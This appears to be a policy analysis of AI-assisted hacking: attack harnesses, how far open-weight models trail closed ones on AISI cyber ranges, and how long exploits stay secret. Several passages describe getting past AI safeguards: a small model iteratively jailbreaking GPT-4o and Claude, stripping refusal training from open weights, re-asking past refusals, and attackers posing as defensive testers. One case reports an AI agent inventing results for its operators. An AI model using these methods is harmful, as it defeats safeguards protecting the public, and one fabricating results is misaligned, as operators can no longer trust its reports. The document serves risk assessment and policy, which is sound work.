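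Team Cymru observed 21 servers running CyberStrikeAI between 20 January and 26 February 2026, most in China, Singapore and Hong Kong. It thinks the developer has some ties to the Chinese government, partly because the developer advertised an award from a state-run vulnerability database and later removed the mention. The suspected ties do not explain how a Russian-speaking criminal got the tool, but the criminal could have downloaded it.

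Attackers don't need a harness designed for hacking. Check Point Research's *AI Threat Landscape Digest March-April 2026* found that several criminal operations had used Claude Code, Anthropic's ordinary programming tool. In one, a single operator broke into nine Mexican government agencies and had the AI run 5,317 commands. Unit 42, the research team at the security company Palo Alto Networks, recovered logs from another attacker who mainly used DeepSeek with Hermes Agent, a general-purpose harness.

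Specialised harnesses may be more common than these cases suggest. Unit 42's *An AI-Assisted Cyber Attack* reports that a ransomware attacker told investigators about using "attack-specific agentic AI frameworks". But if ordinary programming harnesses already work this well, keeping the specialised ones private would probably have a limited effect.

### *Restricting the Model, Missing the System*

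An attacker may not need a restricted model if a harness adds enough to a weak one. In *Restricting the Model, Missing the System*, Riegler, Schwall and colleagues (2026) argue that offensive ability comes from the model and its harness together, and conclude that restricting models is necessary but not sufficient.

They tested this with LFM2.5-1.2B-Thinking, an open-weight model with 1.2 billion weights, small enough to run on an ordinary laptop. Their target was a program of about 550 lines in which they had planted nine flaws, each of a different type. They also included safe uses of risky functions to mislead tools that search only for keywords.

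The full harness worked in two stages. Seven copies of the model first searched the source code in different roles, using hand-written patterns that matched typical mistakes. The harness then fed the program large numbers of malformed inputs and checked for memory errors, a technique called fuzzing. The researchers wrote the starting inputs by hand, and the model produced variations on them.

They then switched off the hand-written patterns, the starting inputs and a step that corrected the model's labels, so the model had to find the flaws and write the test inputs itself.

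| Setup | Planted flaws found |
|---|---|
| Full harness | 9 of 9, in about four minutes on a laptop |
| Without the hand-made parts, counting crashes the model caused | 0 of 9 |
| Without the hand-made parts, counting lines the model correctly flagged | 2 of 9 |

Conventional techniques found almost all the flaws, so the large gap does not mean that the harness made the model much better at finding them. The patterns and hand-made inputs accounted for seven of the nine, and another part of the harness also found the only flaw credited to the model's own reading. The tools would probably have found most of the flaws without an AI model.

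The researchers themselves warn that an evaluator who credited the model with finding all nine flaws would be badly wrong, and they treat the experiment as a case study. They had refined the harness over five versions against the same nine flaws. An earlier version scored 100% because it read the answers from comments in the code. They did not test a larger model, so the experiment cannot show whether a better model would need less help. Finding a flaw is only part of an attack, and the harness did not build working exploits.

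Riegler and colleagues cite a project called AgentFlow, which is better evidence that a harness can improve a model's performance. The same model completed between about 20% and 80% of 89 computing tasks, depending on the harness. AgentFlow also searched automatically for a better harness for an open-weight model, and the resulting system found ten previously unknown flaws in a widely used web browser, all of which the browser's maker confirmed. The search used 192 graphics processors for a week, but someone who downloaded the finished harness would not have to repeat it.

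In their other experiment, Riegler and colleagues had five copies of the small model try to talk GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 out of their refusals. The copies shared successful prompts and varied them over 15 rounds, making 225 attempts against each target. An automated judge counted 61% of the attempts on GPT-4o and 40% of those on Claude as successes. One of the researchers then read those successes and found that 45.8% of all attempts on GPT-4o had produced usable harmful content, compared with none on Claude.

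So the automated score badly overstated the danger from Claude, partly because the judge counted some carefully structured refusals as compliance. The score of zero depends on one person's reading. Automated graders using a looser standard put Claude between 2% and 12%, and GPT-4o still did much worse. The automated judge scored the small model's success rate against GPT-4o at 33% in the first two rounds and 66% over the last eight. A small model can therefore learn to get around a stronger model's refusals, at least if those refusals are weak. Both target models were out of date by mid-2026.

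### Does a good harness still take an expert?

Restricting stronger models could still stop most attackers. In the researchers' own results, the small model caused no crashes without the flaw-finding harness, and few attackers have the skills to build one. Building it took months, knowledge of software flaws, and the care to notice that an early version was cheating.

Riegler and colleagues accept that the need for expertise is a barrier for the typical attacker, but reply that policy on offensive AI is aimed mainly at state-backed groups and organised criminals, who can build harnesses themselves. Once somebody publishes a harness, others can use it without repeating the work.

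The first part of this reply is convincing for states, but less so for criminals, many of whom depend on other people's tools. Whether the second part holds depends on the harness. A general one like HexStrike can be useful against many targets straight away. The harness in the paper was tuned to nine known flaws, so someone using it to attack a hospital would need new patterns and test inputs, which again takes expertise.

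The FortiGate attacker's record tests the objection. The attacker had open-source tools, commercial AI models and apparently a published hacking harness, but still failed at most things beyond simple, automated attacks. According to AWS, the attacker couldn't adapt when a plan went wrong and moved on from well-defended targets. The attacker still compromised more than 600 devices that didn't require much adaptation. For now, a published harness probably helps an unskilled attacker reach more weak targets but doesn't make strong ones much easier to break into. A better model could change that by doing more of the adapting itself.

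Riegler and colleagues plan to release their harness openly, withholding only the harmful answers it obtained from the larger models. They argue that it adds little to what attackers already have, and that vetting users would mainly exclude poorly funded defenders and regulators. They also think whoever builds a harness should have to assess what the whole system can do, although they admit that attackers would ignore this requirement. Their case for openness is persuasive for a harness that found nine planted flaws in a small program, but it would be harder to make for one that finds unknown flaws in a browser millions of people use.

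## How far do open-weight models lag restricted models in hacking ability?

A better model would help attackers who now give up when a plan goes wrong. The best models are closed, meaning their developers do not release the weights. The open-weight lag is the time between the release of a closed model and the release of an open-weight model that performs as well on the same tests. In hacking tests during 2026, this lag was usually four to seven months.

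### Measuring the lag

Testers measure the lag by running open and closed models on the same tasks, finding the closed model whose results the open one matches, and counting the time between their release dates. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has tested models' hacking ability since 2023. Its paper *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) was its first public estimate of the lag.

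AISI used two kinds of test. The first was a set of 70 short tasks in areas such as finding flaws, attacking websites and breaking encryption. The easiest 18 need only a general technical background, and the hardest 8 usually require ten years' experience. The second was a cyber range, a simulated network that the model has to break into by itself. The main range, The Last Ones, has about 20 machines and a 32-step attack path that would take a human expert roughly 20 hours to complete.

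Z.AI released its open-weight GLM-5.2 in June 2026. On the short tasks it did about as well as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, so it was four months behind. On the simulated network it got only as far as Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, a lag of almost seven months. The published range of four to seven months comes from these two results.

AISI is less confident in the network result because it has only a few ranges, compared with many short tasks. GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 as far as step 11, then stalled. It may have lacked the hacking skill for the next step or been unable to keep a long plan going. If planning was the problem, an attacker with a better harness might get further with the same model.

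The other open-weight model in the study, DeepSeek V4-Pro, was about five months behind on the short tasks. On the network it did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had never been among the best closed models at hacking. V4-Pro therefore lagged by more than seven months there, outside the published range of four to seven months. That range describes the best open-weight model at the time, and others can be further behind.

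For models released between January and September 2025, AISI had measured a lag of six to ten months, so the lag had shrunk by mid-2026. But GLM-5.2 caught up with models from before April 2026, when Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 brought some of the largest jumps AISI had seen. In July it was unclear whether any open-weight model would match those jumps as quickly.

### Kimi K3 and exploit development

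Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026, with the weights due by 27 July. AISI tested it together with its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and CAISI (2026) published the results a week after the release.

In The Last Ones, K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, while the two strongest closed models completed it in six and seven out of ten.

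The gap was wider in exploit development. ExploitBench, a test from Carnegie Mellon University, gives each model descriptions of 41 known flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. Models earn partial credit for each stage they reach, up to arbitrary code execution, which means making the browser run any code the attacker chooses. K3 scored 32% overall, against 24% for GLM-5.2, but K3 never reached the final stage. The best closed models reached it on an average of 20 flaws.

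K3's lag depends heavily on the test. According to Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026), no model had completed The Last Ones before Mythos Preview did so in three of ten attempts. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April, and a little over three months later an open-weight developer had a model that could complete the attack at least occasionally. One success in ten attempts is weak evidence, though, and K3's average shows that it usually failed about halfway through. K3 had not caught up at all in exploit development.

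K3's weakness at exploits may come partly from distillation. Anthropic's filters block answers about advanced attacks, so a developer that trains on Claude's answers gets few on that subject. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests this explanation, and it fits the results, but nobody outside Moonshot knows what K3 was trained on. The pattern appeared again in October, when Epoch AI tested GLM 5.3, another open-weight model. GLM 5.3 attacked every version of Firefox it was given but failed against Chrome.

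The lag also varied from test to test in an earlier CAISI comparison of OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss with Anthropic's closed Opus 4. On Cybench, a set of hacking-contest problems, gpt-oss was slightly ahead, 49.5% to 46.9%. On CVE-Bench, which uses real flaws in web applications, Opus 4 led 66.7% to 42.2%.

### Kimi K3.1 Pro and Mythos 5

Three months later, Moonshot AI released Kimi K3.1 Pro, which its *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes as Kimi K3 with much more of the training that follows a model's initial learning from text. On 8 December, AISI reported in *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) that it was the first open-weight model to perform comparably to Mythos 5, the restricted model Anthropic had launched in June.

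The comparison used three new ranges with stronger defences than The Last Ones. *Open-Weight Kimi K3.1 Pro Matches Claude Mythos 5 in UK Cyber Tests* (Faisal, 2026) gives details of each.

| Range | What the model faced | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doing Life | A small company network with antivirus and other basic defences; the model started inside | 3 of 10 full attacks; step 20 of 23 on average | 2 of 10 full attacks; step 19 of 23 on average |
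| Doing Life Advanced | Patched machines and restricted accounts; the model started outside, with one vulnerable website to attack | 1 of 10 full attacks | No full attack; best attempt reached step 21 of 23 |
| Zero Energy | No planted way in and no known weakness | No full attack in 12 attempts | No full attack in 12 attempts |

A difference of one success in ten attempts is very weak evidence that one model is better than the other. For a model that succeeds three times in ten, the 95% confidence interval for its true success rate runs from about 7% to 65%. The models' similar average progress in both Doing Life ranges is better evidence that they are comparable. K3.1 Pro could still be somewhat better or worse than Mythos 5 without these tests showing it.

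K3.1 Pro refused none of the tasks. *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic's Mythos at hacking, UK tests find* (Martin, 2026) reports that a successful attack cost about $42 to run, which seems to exclude failed attempts. If a failed attempt also costs $42, an attacker would pay about $140 per success on Doing Life and $420 on the harder version, though even $420 is very little to a ransomware gang. Failed attempts may cost more than $42 because the model keeps going until its budget runs out.

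AISI did not test K3.1 Pro on exploit development, where K3 had been furthest behind. Moonshot has its own test of exploiting real software flaws, and Constantin (2026) gives the scores in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*.

| Model | Tasks solved on Moonshot's exploit test |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open model | 85.7% |
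| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained without removing hacking material | 90.5% |

K3.1 Pro is much better at exploits than K3. Moonshot says the new model is still behind the best closed models, so the lag in exploit development is probably longer than the lag on AISI's networks, but no one has published a figure for it.

### Does the lag end in October or November?

Moonshot made K3.1 Pro available through its own apps and API on 23 October and promised to release the weights by 4 November. AISI confirms that the weights came out in November. If Moonshot met its deadline, measuring the lag to the weights' release instead of to 23 October adds at most 12 days.

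The choice of starting date matters more. Mythos 5 came out on 9 June, but Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) found that it was only modestly better at hacking than Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had announced two months earlier. AISI's ten attempts per range are probably too few to distinguish the two models reliably. If Mythos Preview would have done about as well, the lag should be measured from April.

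| Counting from | To the hosted release, 23 October | To the weights, 4 November |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5, 9 June | 4.5 months | 4.9 months |
| Mythos Preview, 7 April | 6.5 months | 6.9 months |

All four figures fall within AISI's range of four to seven months, but two are near the bottom and two near the top, so the K3.1 Pro result can't show whether the lag has changed since July.

From 23 October, anyone with an account could use the model, and it would attempt the attacks without having to be tricked. But until the weights came out in November, Moonshot could see the prompts and close the account. October is therefore probably the more important end date for a criminal who already uses stolen cards and false names, and November for an intelligence service that wants to hide its targets.

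Other models could have a longer gap between their hosted release and the publication of their weights. If a developer offered a hosted model for six months before publishing the weights, a lag measured to the hosted release would understate by six months how long the weights were unavailable.

### Independent estimates

Lyptus Research, an AI safety group, measured the lag differently, according to 4o4-ai's *Import AI 452*. The group estimated how long each of 291 tasks would take a human expert, with help from ten professional hackers. A model's score is the length of task it completes half the time. The best closed models in early 2026 scored about 3.2 hours, and the open-weight GLM-5 was 5.7 months behind.

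Lyptus also found that the length of task models can handle had doubled every 5.7 months since 2024, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*. This doubling time matches the lag by coincidence. If task length doubles every *D* months and open models are *L* months behind, the best closed models can do tasks 2^(*L*/*D*) times as long. When *L* and *D* are equal, that means twice as long, so if the best closed models could manage a three-hour task, the best open ones could manage an hour and a half.

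The lag may have fallen from 6–10 months to 4–7 months because all models were improving faster, while open models stayed about half as capable as closed ones. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* estimated that the length of hacking tasks models could complete was doubling about every eight months up to mid-2025. By the same formula, a lag of 6–10 months at that speed means that closed models can do tasks 1.7 to 2.4 times as long as open models can. With Lyptus's faster doubling time, a lag of 4–7 months means 1.6 to 2.3 times as long. This check is rough, because the doubling times come from different tests and AISI described its own as an upper bound.

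Epoch AI combined about fifteen hacking benchmarks into one index and found that Mythos Preview, a closed model, was roughly seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. GPT-5.5, also closed, was about three months ahead. The evidence of a jump was strong for exploit development but unclear for finding flaws. Companies found far more flaws after they got Mythos Preview, but they also spent far more money looking. The maintainers of curl, which is heavily checked free software, found only one minor flaw with the model.

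In October 2026, K3.1 Pro matched Mythos 5, which is slightly stronger than Mythos Preview, on AISI's networks. If open-weight models had followed the old trend, they would have reached Mythos Preview's level between March and June 2027, after the usual four to seven months plus another seven.

This might mean that open-weight developers made a jump of their own, which would fit the rise from 33.3% to 81% in three months on Moonshot's exploit test. It could also be due to differences between the tests, because Epoch AI's index mostly measures exploit development and AISI's ranges measure whole attacks on networks. Both explanations are probably partly right. The interval is wide enough that Mythos Preview may have been only three months ahead, in which case K3.1 Pro arrived roughly when the old trend predicted.

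Martin reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) expects open-weight models to match today's best closed models during 2027. The best closed models are now stronger than Mythos 5. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra have both broken into Zero Energy, the range that Mythos 5 and K3.1 Pro failed to break into, and Faisal says they did so in every completed run. The NCSC called this "a significant step up in cyber capability" in a post quoted in KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change*.

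The recent lag of four to seven months, counted from the NCSC's post of 1 December, would end between April and July 2027. The forecast allows for a somewhat longer lag, which seems sensible because Zero Energy has no planted path for a model to find and no open-weight model is known to have solved it even once.

### Removable safeguards

AISI and CAISI tested the closed models with their safeguards switched off, but ordinary customers have to use those models with the safeguards on. An attacker without special access may therefore find K3.1 Pro more useful than a closed model that scores higher in these tests.

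*Responding to the Risks of Open-Weight AI Models*, a September 2026 commentary from the British defence think tank RUSI, describes two main kinds of safeguard. Developers can train a model to refuse harmful requests, and that training stays in the weights when people download them. Developers can also run classifiers, separate programs that block dangerous prompts and answers. Whoever runs a downloaded model decides whether to use classifiers.

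Trained refusals are easy to remove. RUSI cites researchers at Palisade Research who removed the safety training from the smallest version of Meta's Llama 3 in about five minutes, for less than a dollar. A version almost nine times larger took them well under an hour. Removing refusals from a model of K3's size would take much more hardware, but AISI's testers didn't have to remove anything. DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused a task, but they got past the refusals by asking again.

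Attackers can also look for a company that hosts open-weight models without filters. RUSI reviewed the public documentation of five prominent hosts, and none described a mandatory classifier for every prompt and answer. Some may filter more than they disclose, but a blocked customer can try the same model on another host.

Moonshot removed material about cyberattacks from K3.1 Pro's training data so that the release would not extend what freely available models could do. The model's exploit test score fell from 90.5% to 81%, just below that of DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash, which the unfiltered version would have beaten. Moonshot achieved its modest aim on that test, but the released model still solved more than twice as many tasks as K3.

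Removing hacking data from a model's training is probably harder to reverse than training it to refuse, because someone has to teach the model the missing skills. But a well-funded group could collect hacking examples and continue the training. Moonshot made K3.1 Pro by training Kimi K3 further, and the results show how much this can achieve. So a model's score when its weights come out is a minimum for what others may later get from it.

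### From simulated networks to real ones

None of the ranges had human defenders. A model could set off an alarm at every step without consequence, because nobody would disconnect the machine or change the passwords. The NCSC observed in March that attacks by current models tend to be noisy and fairly easy to detect (cited in Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026, *Sovereign by necessity?*). A model that takes over three of ten undefended networks would probably take over fewer if they were defended. The Doing Life ranges also contained a planted route to the target and had no cloud services, which many real companies use.

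These limits affect estimates of each model's danger more than estimates of the lag between them. Neither model faced defenders, so the comparison could still be fair. It would be misleading if one model was much stealthier than the other, and the ranges can't show this because they don't penalise activity that defenders would be likely to detect.

Other features of the tests may have made the lag look longer than it is. AISI says its July results probably slightly underestimate what open-weight models can do, because it didn't try to get the best performance from each one. An attacker with months to work could write better prompts and build a better harness. More computing can also make a large difference. In the Lyptus study, the length of the tasks GPT-5.3 Codex could handle rose from 3.1 hours to 10.5 hours when the researchers raised its budget from two million to ten million tokens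 (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes).

Open-weight models also allow more attempts for the same money. A full run on The Last Ones cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. For the price of one Opus run, an attacker could run V4-Pro about 70 times. Extra attempts help only if the model can sometimes complete every necessary step, which may be why V4-Pro's low price has not made it the obvious choice for attackers.

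Those prices are for using somebody else's servers. Running Kimi K3 privately requires eight of Nvidia's B300 chips or similar hardware, which RUSI estimates would cost £220,000–260,000 to buy or £31,000–34,000 a month to rent. One month's rent is about the price of a thousand successful K3.1 Pro attacks through a hosted service. States and the larger ransomware gangs can afford it, but most other criminals would have to use a host, which keeps records and can cooperate with the police.

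A lagging model is also good enough to attack many real targets. Woodward and Rogoyski point out that the AI-run campaigns seen so far relied on familiar weaknesses such as unpatched systems, default passwords and exposed services. The FortiGate attacks are an example. The lag matters most for difficult targets, such as Chrome or a well-run network, where older models fail.

### What recorded attacks show

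In July, Lawfare described open-weight models as already extremely useful for several kinds of offensive task. It cited a safety evaluation of an earlier Kimi model, which did well on structured hacking problems. However, RUSI found in September that most documented criminal use of AI had involved closed models.

The best-known case is an espionage campaign that Anthropic detected in September 2025 and attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. According to Woodward and Rogoyski, the group built a framework around Anthropic's coding agent and told the model that it was doing defensive testing. The AI carried out an estimated 80–90% of the tactical work against about thirty organisations, and a few intrusions succeeded. It also invented results, so the operators had to check its work.

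That campaign took place before Anthropic released Opus 4.5. Nine months later, anyone could download GLM-5.2, which matched Opus 4.5 on AISI's simulated network. An attacker could now repeat the campaign with a model that is probably at least as good at hacking as the one used then, and no developer would be able to detect it.

Published cases may understate how often attackers use open-weight models. Anthropic and OpenAI can search their own customers' conversations for misuse and publish what they find, but nobody can do that for a model on a criminal's own server. Even if half of all AI-assisted attacks used open-weight models, published cases would come mostly from closed ones. The known open-weight cases tend to come to light through attackers' mistakes, as when Unit 42 recovered the logs of an intruder who mainly used DeepSeek.

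Still, the preference for closed models may be partly real. Closed models are better and need no special hardware, and several attackers have got past their refusals with a false story. Data Governance Signal's *UK AI Security Institute finds open-weight Kimi K3.1 Pro matches Claude Mythos* lists a November report from Google about attackers who used stolen credentials for AI models. Attackers who take the trouble to steal logins evidently don't yet get everything they need from free open-weight models.

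The overall number of attacks doesn't settle the question either. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports that in September software makers were issuing patches at record rates, but nobody had observed a comparable rise in attacks. Data Governance Signal notes that by late November the NCSC was reporting a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks. Both reports can be true if attackers are using AI for intrusions they would have attempted anyway.

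It is too early to learn much from these reports about K3.1 Pro, whose weights had been public for about a month when AISI published its results. Investigators often take months to find an intrusion, and they can identify the model an attacker used only if they recover the attacker's files or get records from a host.

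## How long can an offensive capability be kept secret?

The best closed models have recently kept their lead in hacking for a few months. An exploit can stay secret for years, until somebody else finds the same flaw independently or the exploit leaks from its holders.

### How often does somebody else find the same flaw?

Heartbleed, a flaw in the widely used encryption software OpenSSL, went unnoticed for a little over two years until a Google researcher and a Finnish security company found it separately in 2014, within days of each other. A government that keeps a flaw secret risks another state or a gang finding it too and using it against that government's citizens.

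Two studies from 2017 tried to measure the risk that a secret flaw will be discovered. One of them, RAND's *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (Ablon, 2017), examined about 200 zero-days that a private research group had collected over 14 years. The average exploit lasted 6.9 years before the flaw became public, and outsiders found and disclosed about 5.7% of the flaws within a year, according to *Bug Collisions Meet Government Vulnerability Disclosure* (Herr, Ablon and colleagues, 2017), a joint presentation by researchers from both studies.

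The other study, *Taking Stock* (Herr, Schneier and Morris, 2017), found more rediscovery. It examined records of 2,679 flaws, nearly all of high or critical severity, and counted those that two or more parties had reported independently.

| Software | Flaws in the sample | Share with more than one finder |
|---|---|---|
| Chrome | 1,798 | 10.8% |
| Firefox | 472 | 14.0% |
| Android | 352 | 21.9% |
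| OpenSSL | 57 | 3.5% |
| All four | 2,679 | 12.7% |

The first version of this paper, from July 2017, put the rate at 15–20% a year. The October revision replaced that estimate after some of the Chrome "duplicates" turned out to come from Google's own automatic testing system, or from one person reporting the same flaw twice.

Much of the remaining gap between the studies probably comes from differences in who was searching and what they were searching for. RAND compared one group's private collection with what the public found, and the group had presumably picked its flaws for their usefulness in attacks. About 60% of those flaws were in closed-source software. Herr and colleagues compared the findings of members of the public with each other. These people were searching the same popular open-source code, often with similar tools and for the same rewards, and some of the flaws they reported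 may not have been exploitable.

A government's stock of flaws probably looks more like RAND's sample, though Ablon warns against applying the results to different kinds of collections. Only about 127 of RAND's flaws had reliable dates. The Shadow Brokers' release gives a rare look at a real stock, and Herr and colleagues note that somebody else had already found one of its five serious flaws. That would be a rate of 20%, but five flaws from an unknown total are weak evidence.

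Neither study could count discoveries that stayed secret. Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* points out that RAND measured how often zero-days become public, while critics of government secrecy worry mostly about rival agencies that find a flaw and tell no one. If a Russian agency had secretly found one of the flaws in RAND's data, RAND would have counted that flaw as still secret.

Herr and colleagues also had only a short time to observe duplicates, because few people report a flaw once a patch is out. For an open-source project, that window can be as short as seven days. Records were also poor. OpenSSL credited only one of Heartbleed's two finders, so even that well-known rediscovery is missing from the study's duplicates. Some errors inflate the count, such as people reporting a flaw under several names to collect more rewards, but the researchers think their figures are probably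 too low overall.

### From a yearly rate to a stockpile

If an exploit has a chance *r* of being rediscovered each year, the chance that it goes *t* years without being rediscovered is (1 − *r*)^*t*. For *n* independent exploits, the chance that none is rediscovered within a year is (1 − *r*)^*n*.

| Yearly chance of rediscovery | One exploit lasts three years | None of ten found within a year |
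|---|---|---|
| 5.7% (RAND) | 84% | 56% |
| 12.7% (Herr and colleagues, average) | 67% | 26% |
| 15% (low end of their first version) | 61% | 20% |
| 21.9% (Android) | 48% | 8% |

A single exploit is fairly likely to stay secret on any of these figures except Android's, but an agency with ten should not count on keeping them all secret.

The weak point in this arithmetic is its assumption of a constant rate. At a steady 5.7% a year, the average exploit would last about 17 years, not 6.9. An average of 6.9 years would require a steady loss of about 13.5% a year. An exploit would then have a 65% chance of lasting three years, almost the same as the chance calculated from Herr and colleagues' average.

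RAND's two figures may differ because it measures average life from the day the group found the flaw, while the yearly figure covers a stock of flaws of different ages, and the ones that are easy to find have already gone from it. If so, 84% is too optimistic for a new exploit.

Herr and colleagues' data also suggest that the risk of rediscovery is highest early on. A second finder had reported 6.9% of the Chrome flaws within a month and 9.5% within three months, and the share barely rose after that. By then many of the flaws had been patched, so people had stopped reporting them, and the levelling off doesn't mean that a flaw is safe from rediscovery after three months.

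### Why each extra holder matters

If each of *n* people has a chance *p* of leaking the exploit in a given year, independently of the others, the chance of at least one leak that year is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. For 500 people with a 0.1% chance each, this is 39%.

Nobody has measured the 0.1%, so this is only an illustration. It is more useful for seeing what changes the answer.

| Assumption | Chance of at least one leak in a year |
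|---|---|
| 500 people, 0.1% each | 39% |
| 50 people, 0.1% each | 5% |
| 500 people, screening halves each person's risk | 22% |
| 500 people, plus a 5% chance that someone hacks the shared network | 42% |
| 50 people, plus the same 5% | 10% |
| 500 people, with all the risk falling in one year out of ten | 10% on average, 99% in the bad year |

Halving the number of people who know about a capability helps keep it secret as much as halving each person's risk of leaking it. Screening can help more than either if a few people account for most of the risk and the screeners can identify them, but the career of Peter Williams, who sold Trenchant's exploits, gave little reason for suspicion.

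Leaks can have shared causes. A hacked network or supplier exposes the exploit however carefully the holder chooses its staff, so cutting the list from 500 people to 50 removes much less of the total risk. A shared pressure, such as mass layoffs, can also make many people more likely to leak at the same time. In the table's last row, each person's average risk is still 0.1% a year, but the leaks happen together. The holder has nine years without a leak, which could easily persuade it that its controls work.

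The number of holders can affect an exploit's chance of staying secret more than the difference between the 2017 studies' rediscovery rates. If each of 500 holders has a 0.1% chance of leaking an exploit in a year, it has a 57% chance of getting through the year without a leak or rediscovery at RAND's rate, and 53% at Herr and colleagues' average. With ten holders, the figures are 93% and 86%. Rediscovery is therefore the main risk for a small team inside an agency, while leaks are the main risk for a contractor with several government customers.

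### Is AI making rediscovery more common?

In early 2026, open-source maintainers began to describe a sharp rise in duplicate security reports. Willy Tarreau, who helps handle security reports for the Linux kernel, wrote that the kernel's security list was receiving five to ten reports a day, most of them correct, up from two or three a week about two years earlier. He also wrote that duplicates were now arriving daily, "something that never happened before" (quoted in Willison, 2026).

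Greg Kroah-Hartman, a senior Linux kernel maintainer, also wrote in *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age* (Greg KH, 2026) that different groups were reporting the same flaw within the few days it takes to merge a fix. In May, Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, complained of "different people finding the same things with the same tools", according to GamingOnLinux's *Linux head says AI tools are great* (2026). Under the kernel's reporting rules, *Security bugs*, anyone who finds a flaw with AI should now treat it as public, because several researchers often find the same one on the same day.

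At least one duplicate a day among five to ten reports would be a rate of roughly 10–20%. Herr and colleagues found similar rates in 2017, but over months. The comparison is rough because Tarreau gave no exact count of duplicates.

Some of the rise in matching reports would have happened even if AI tools had no tendency to find the same flaws. The kernel list receives about 20 times as many reports as it did two years earlier, so about 400 times as many pairs of reports could match. Whatever the cause of the rise, a secret flaw is now more likely to be found because more people are searching the same code.

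The security vendor ROI AI (2026) said in *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age* that it had sent about a dozen reports to one large project and that nobody had called any of them a duplicate. This is weak evidence against the maintainers who have noticed duplicates, because even if 15% of reports were duplicates, a dozen in a row without one would happen about one time in seven.

Two experiments tested rediscovery directly. In *HoF-Bench*, Simecek, Babayeva and colleagues (2026) took 95 flaws that their company, AISLE, had found in eight open-source projects with its AI system. They gave the vulnerable files to ten cheap or open-weight models without describing the flaws, and ran each model four times in each of two setups. They counted a flaw as rediscovered only if the model identified the same code, cause, attack and effect.

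The best model found 65 of the 95 flaws, and the best open-weight model found 62. Together, the ten models found 85. Three cheap models, each run four times, found 70 for $66.

The test favored the models. It included only flaws that AI had already found, which left out those that AI tends to miss. The models were also told which files to read. An attacker could run a model on every file in a project, but would have many more false leads to check.

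David and Gervais (2026), in *Benchmarking Mythos-Linked Bug Rediscovery*, got a very different result when they tested three models on six flaws linked to Anthropic's Mythos Preview. These models also received the right files, but they found the intended flaw in only 6 of 54 attempts. GPT-5.5 succeeded five times, an older Claude model once, and Kimi K2, also an older model, never did. Early in an attempt, the models often settled on other suspicious code in the same file.

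Differences in programming language and in the number of tries allowed help explain why the results appear to conflict. All six Mythos-linked flaws were in low-level systems software, which is mostly written in C. In HoF-Bench, the typical model found 81% of the flaws in JavaScript code but only 31% of those in C. When the models were given extra background on the code, nine of the eleven flaws that they all missed were in C. David and Gervais also allowed fewer tries per flaw.

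AI probably shortens the life of some secrets much more than others. A flaw in an ordinary web application may now stay secret only until somebody spends a few dollars looking for it. The most expensive exploits, which are for phones and browsers, may stay secret longer because much of the code they target is written in C and related languages. But stronger models are already helping people find flaws in that kind of code. TechSpot (2026) reports that GLM 5.3 helped to find more than 1,000 critical flaws in large open-source projects, including the Linux kernel, and that the number of catalogued flaws fixed in each Linux release has risen from about 500 to nearly 2,000. An agency that had kept one of those flaws secret can no longer use it against any system that gets the update.

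AI also makes it less safe to assume that exploits are found one at a time. When a better model comes out, many people use it to search the same software for flaws within the same few weeks. An agency with ten exploits might lose none for a year and then four in a month, like the holder in the leak example, who has nine quiet years and one bad one.

No 2026 equivalent of either 2017 study seems to exist, so the current yearly rediscovery rate is unknown. If AI had doubled Herr and colleagues' average to about 25%, an exploit's chance of lasting three years would fall from 67% to about 42%. RAND's 6.9-year average comes from a period when people did most of the searching for vulnerabilities, so planning around it today would be risky.

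### How long the known leaks took

| Capability | From | To | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking Team's exploits | Publication, July 2015 | First known criminal use | Days |
| EternalBlue | Publication, April 2017 | WannaCry | 28 days |
| Trenchant's exploits | Williams's first sale, 2022 | Trenchant learns of a leak | About 2½ years |
| Coruna | First known user, February 2025 | First known criminal use | Most of a year |
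| DarkSword | First known user, November 2025 | Third known user | About two months |
| LLaMA's weights | Release to researchers, February 2023 | Public posting | About a week |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Announcement, April 2026 | Reported unauthorised use | Same day |
| HexStrike-AI | Release, about August 2025 | Criminals' claims of use | About a month |
| Flaws VulnCheck listed in early 2026 | CVE record | First evidence of an attack | 80 days (median) |
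| Hacking ability of closed models | Closed model's release | Comparable open-weight model | Usually 4–7 months |

These intervals cover different stages of a leak, so averaging them would be meaningless. They are also a biased sample, because the table can't include leaks that nobody has discovered.

Records of recent leaks understate how long leaks take to discover, because they omit the ones nobody has found yet. Suppose investigators discover half of all leaks after a month and the other half after five years. Someone who records only leaks that happen from today on will have just the quick discoveries after two years, and will conclude that leaks take a month to discover. The true average is about two and a half years.

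Late detection can make the time between escape and first use look longer than it was, because earlier attacks may have gone unnoticed. The first recorded attack using EternalBlue came 28 days after the exploit was published, so attackers waited at most that long.

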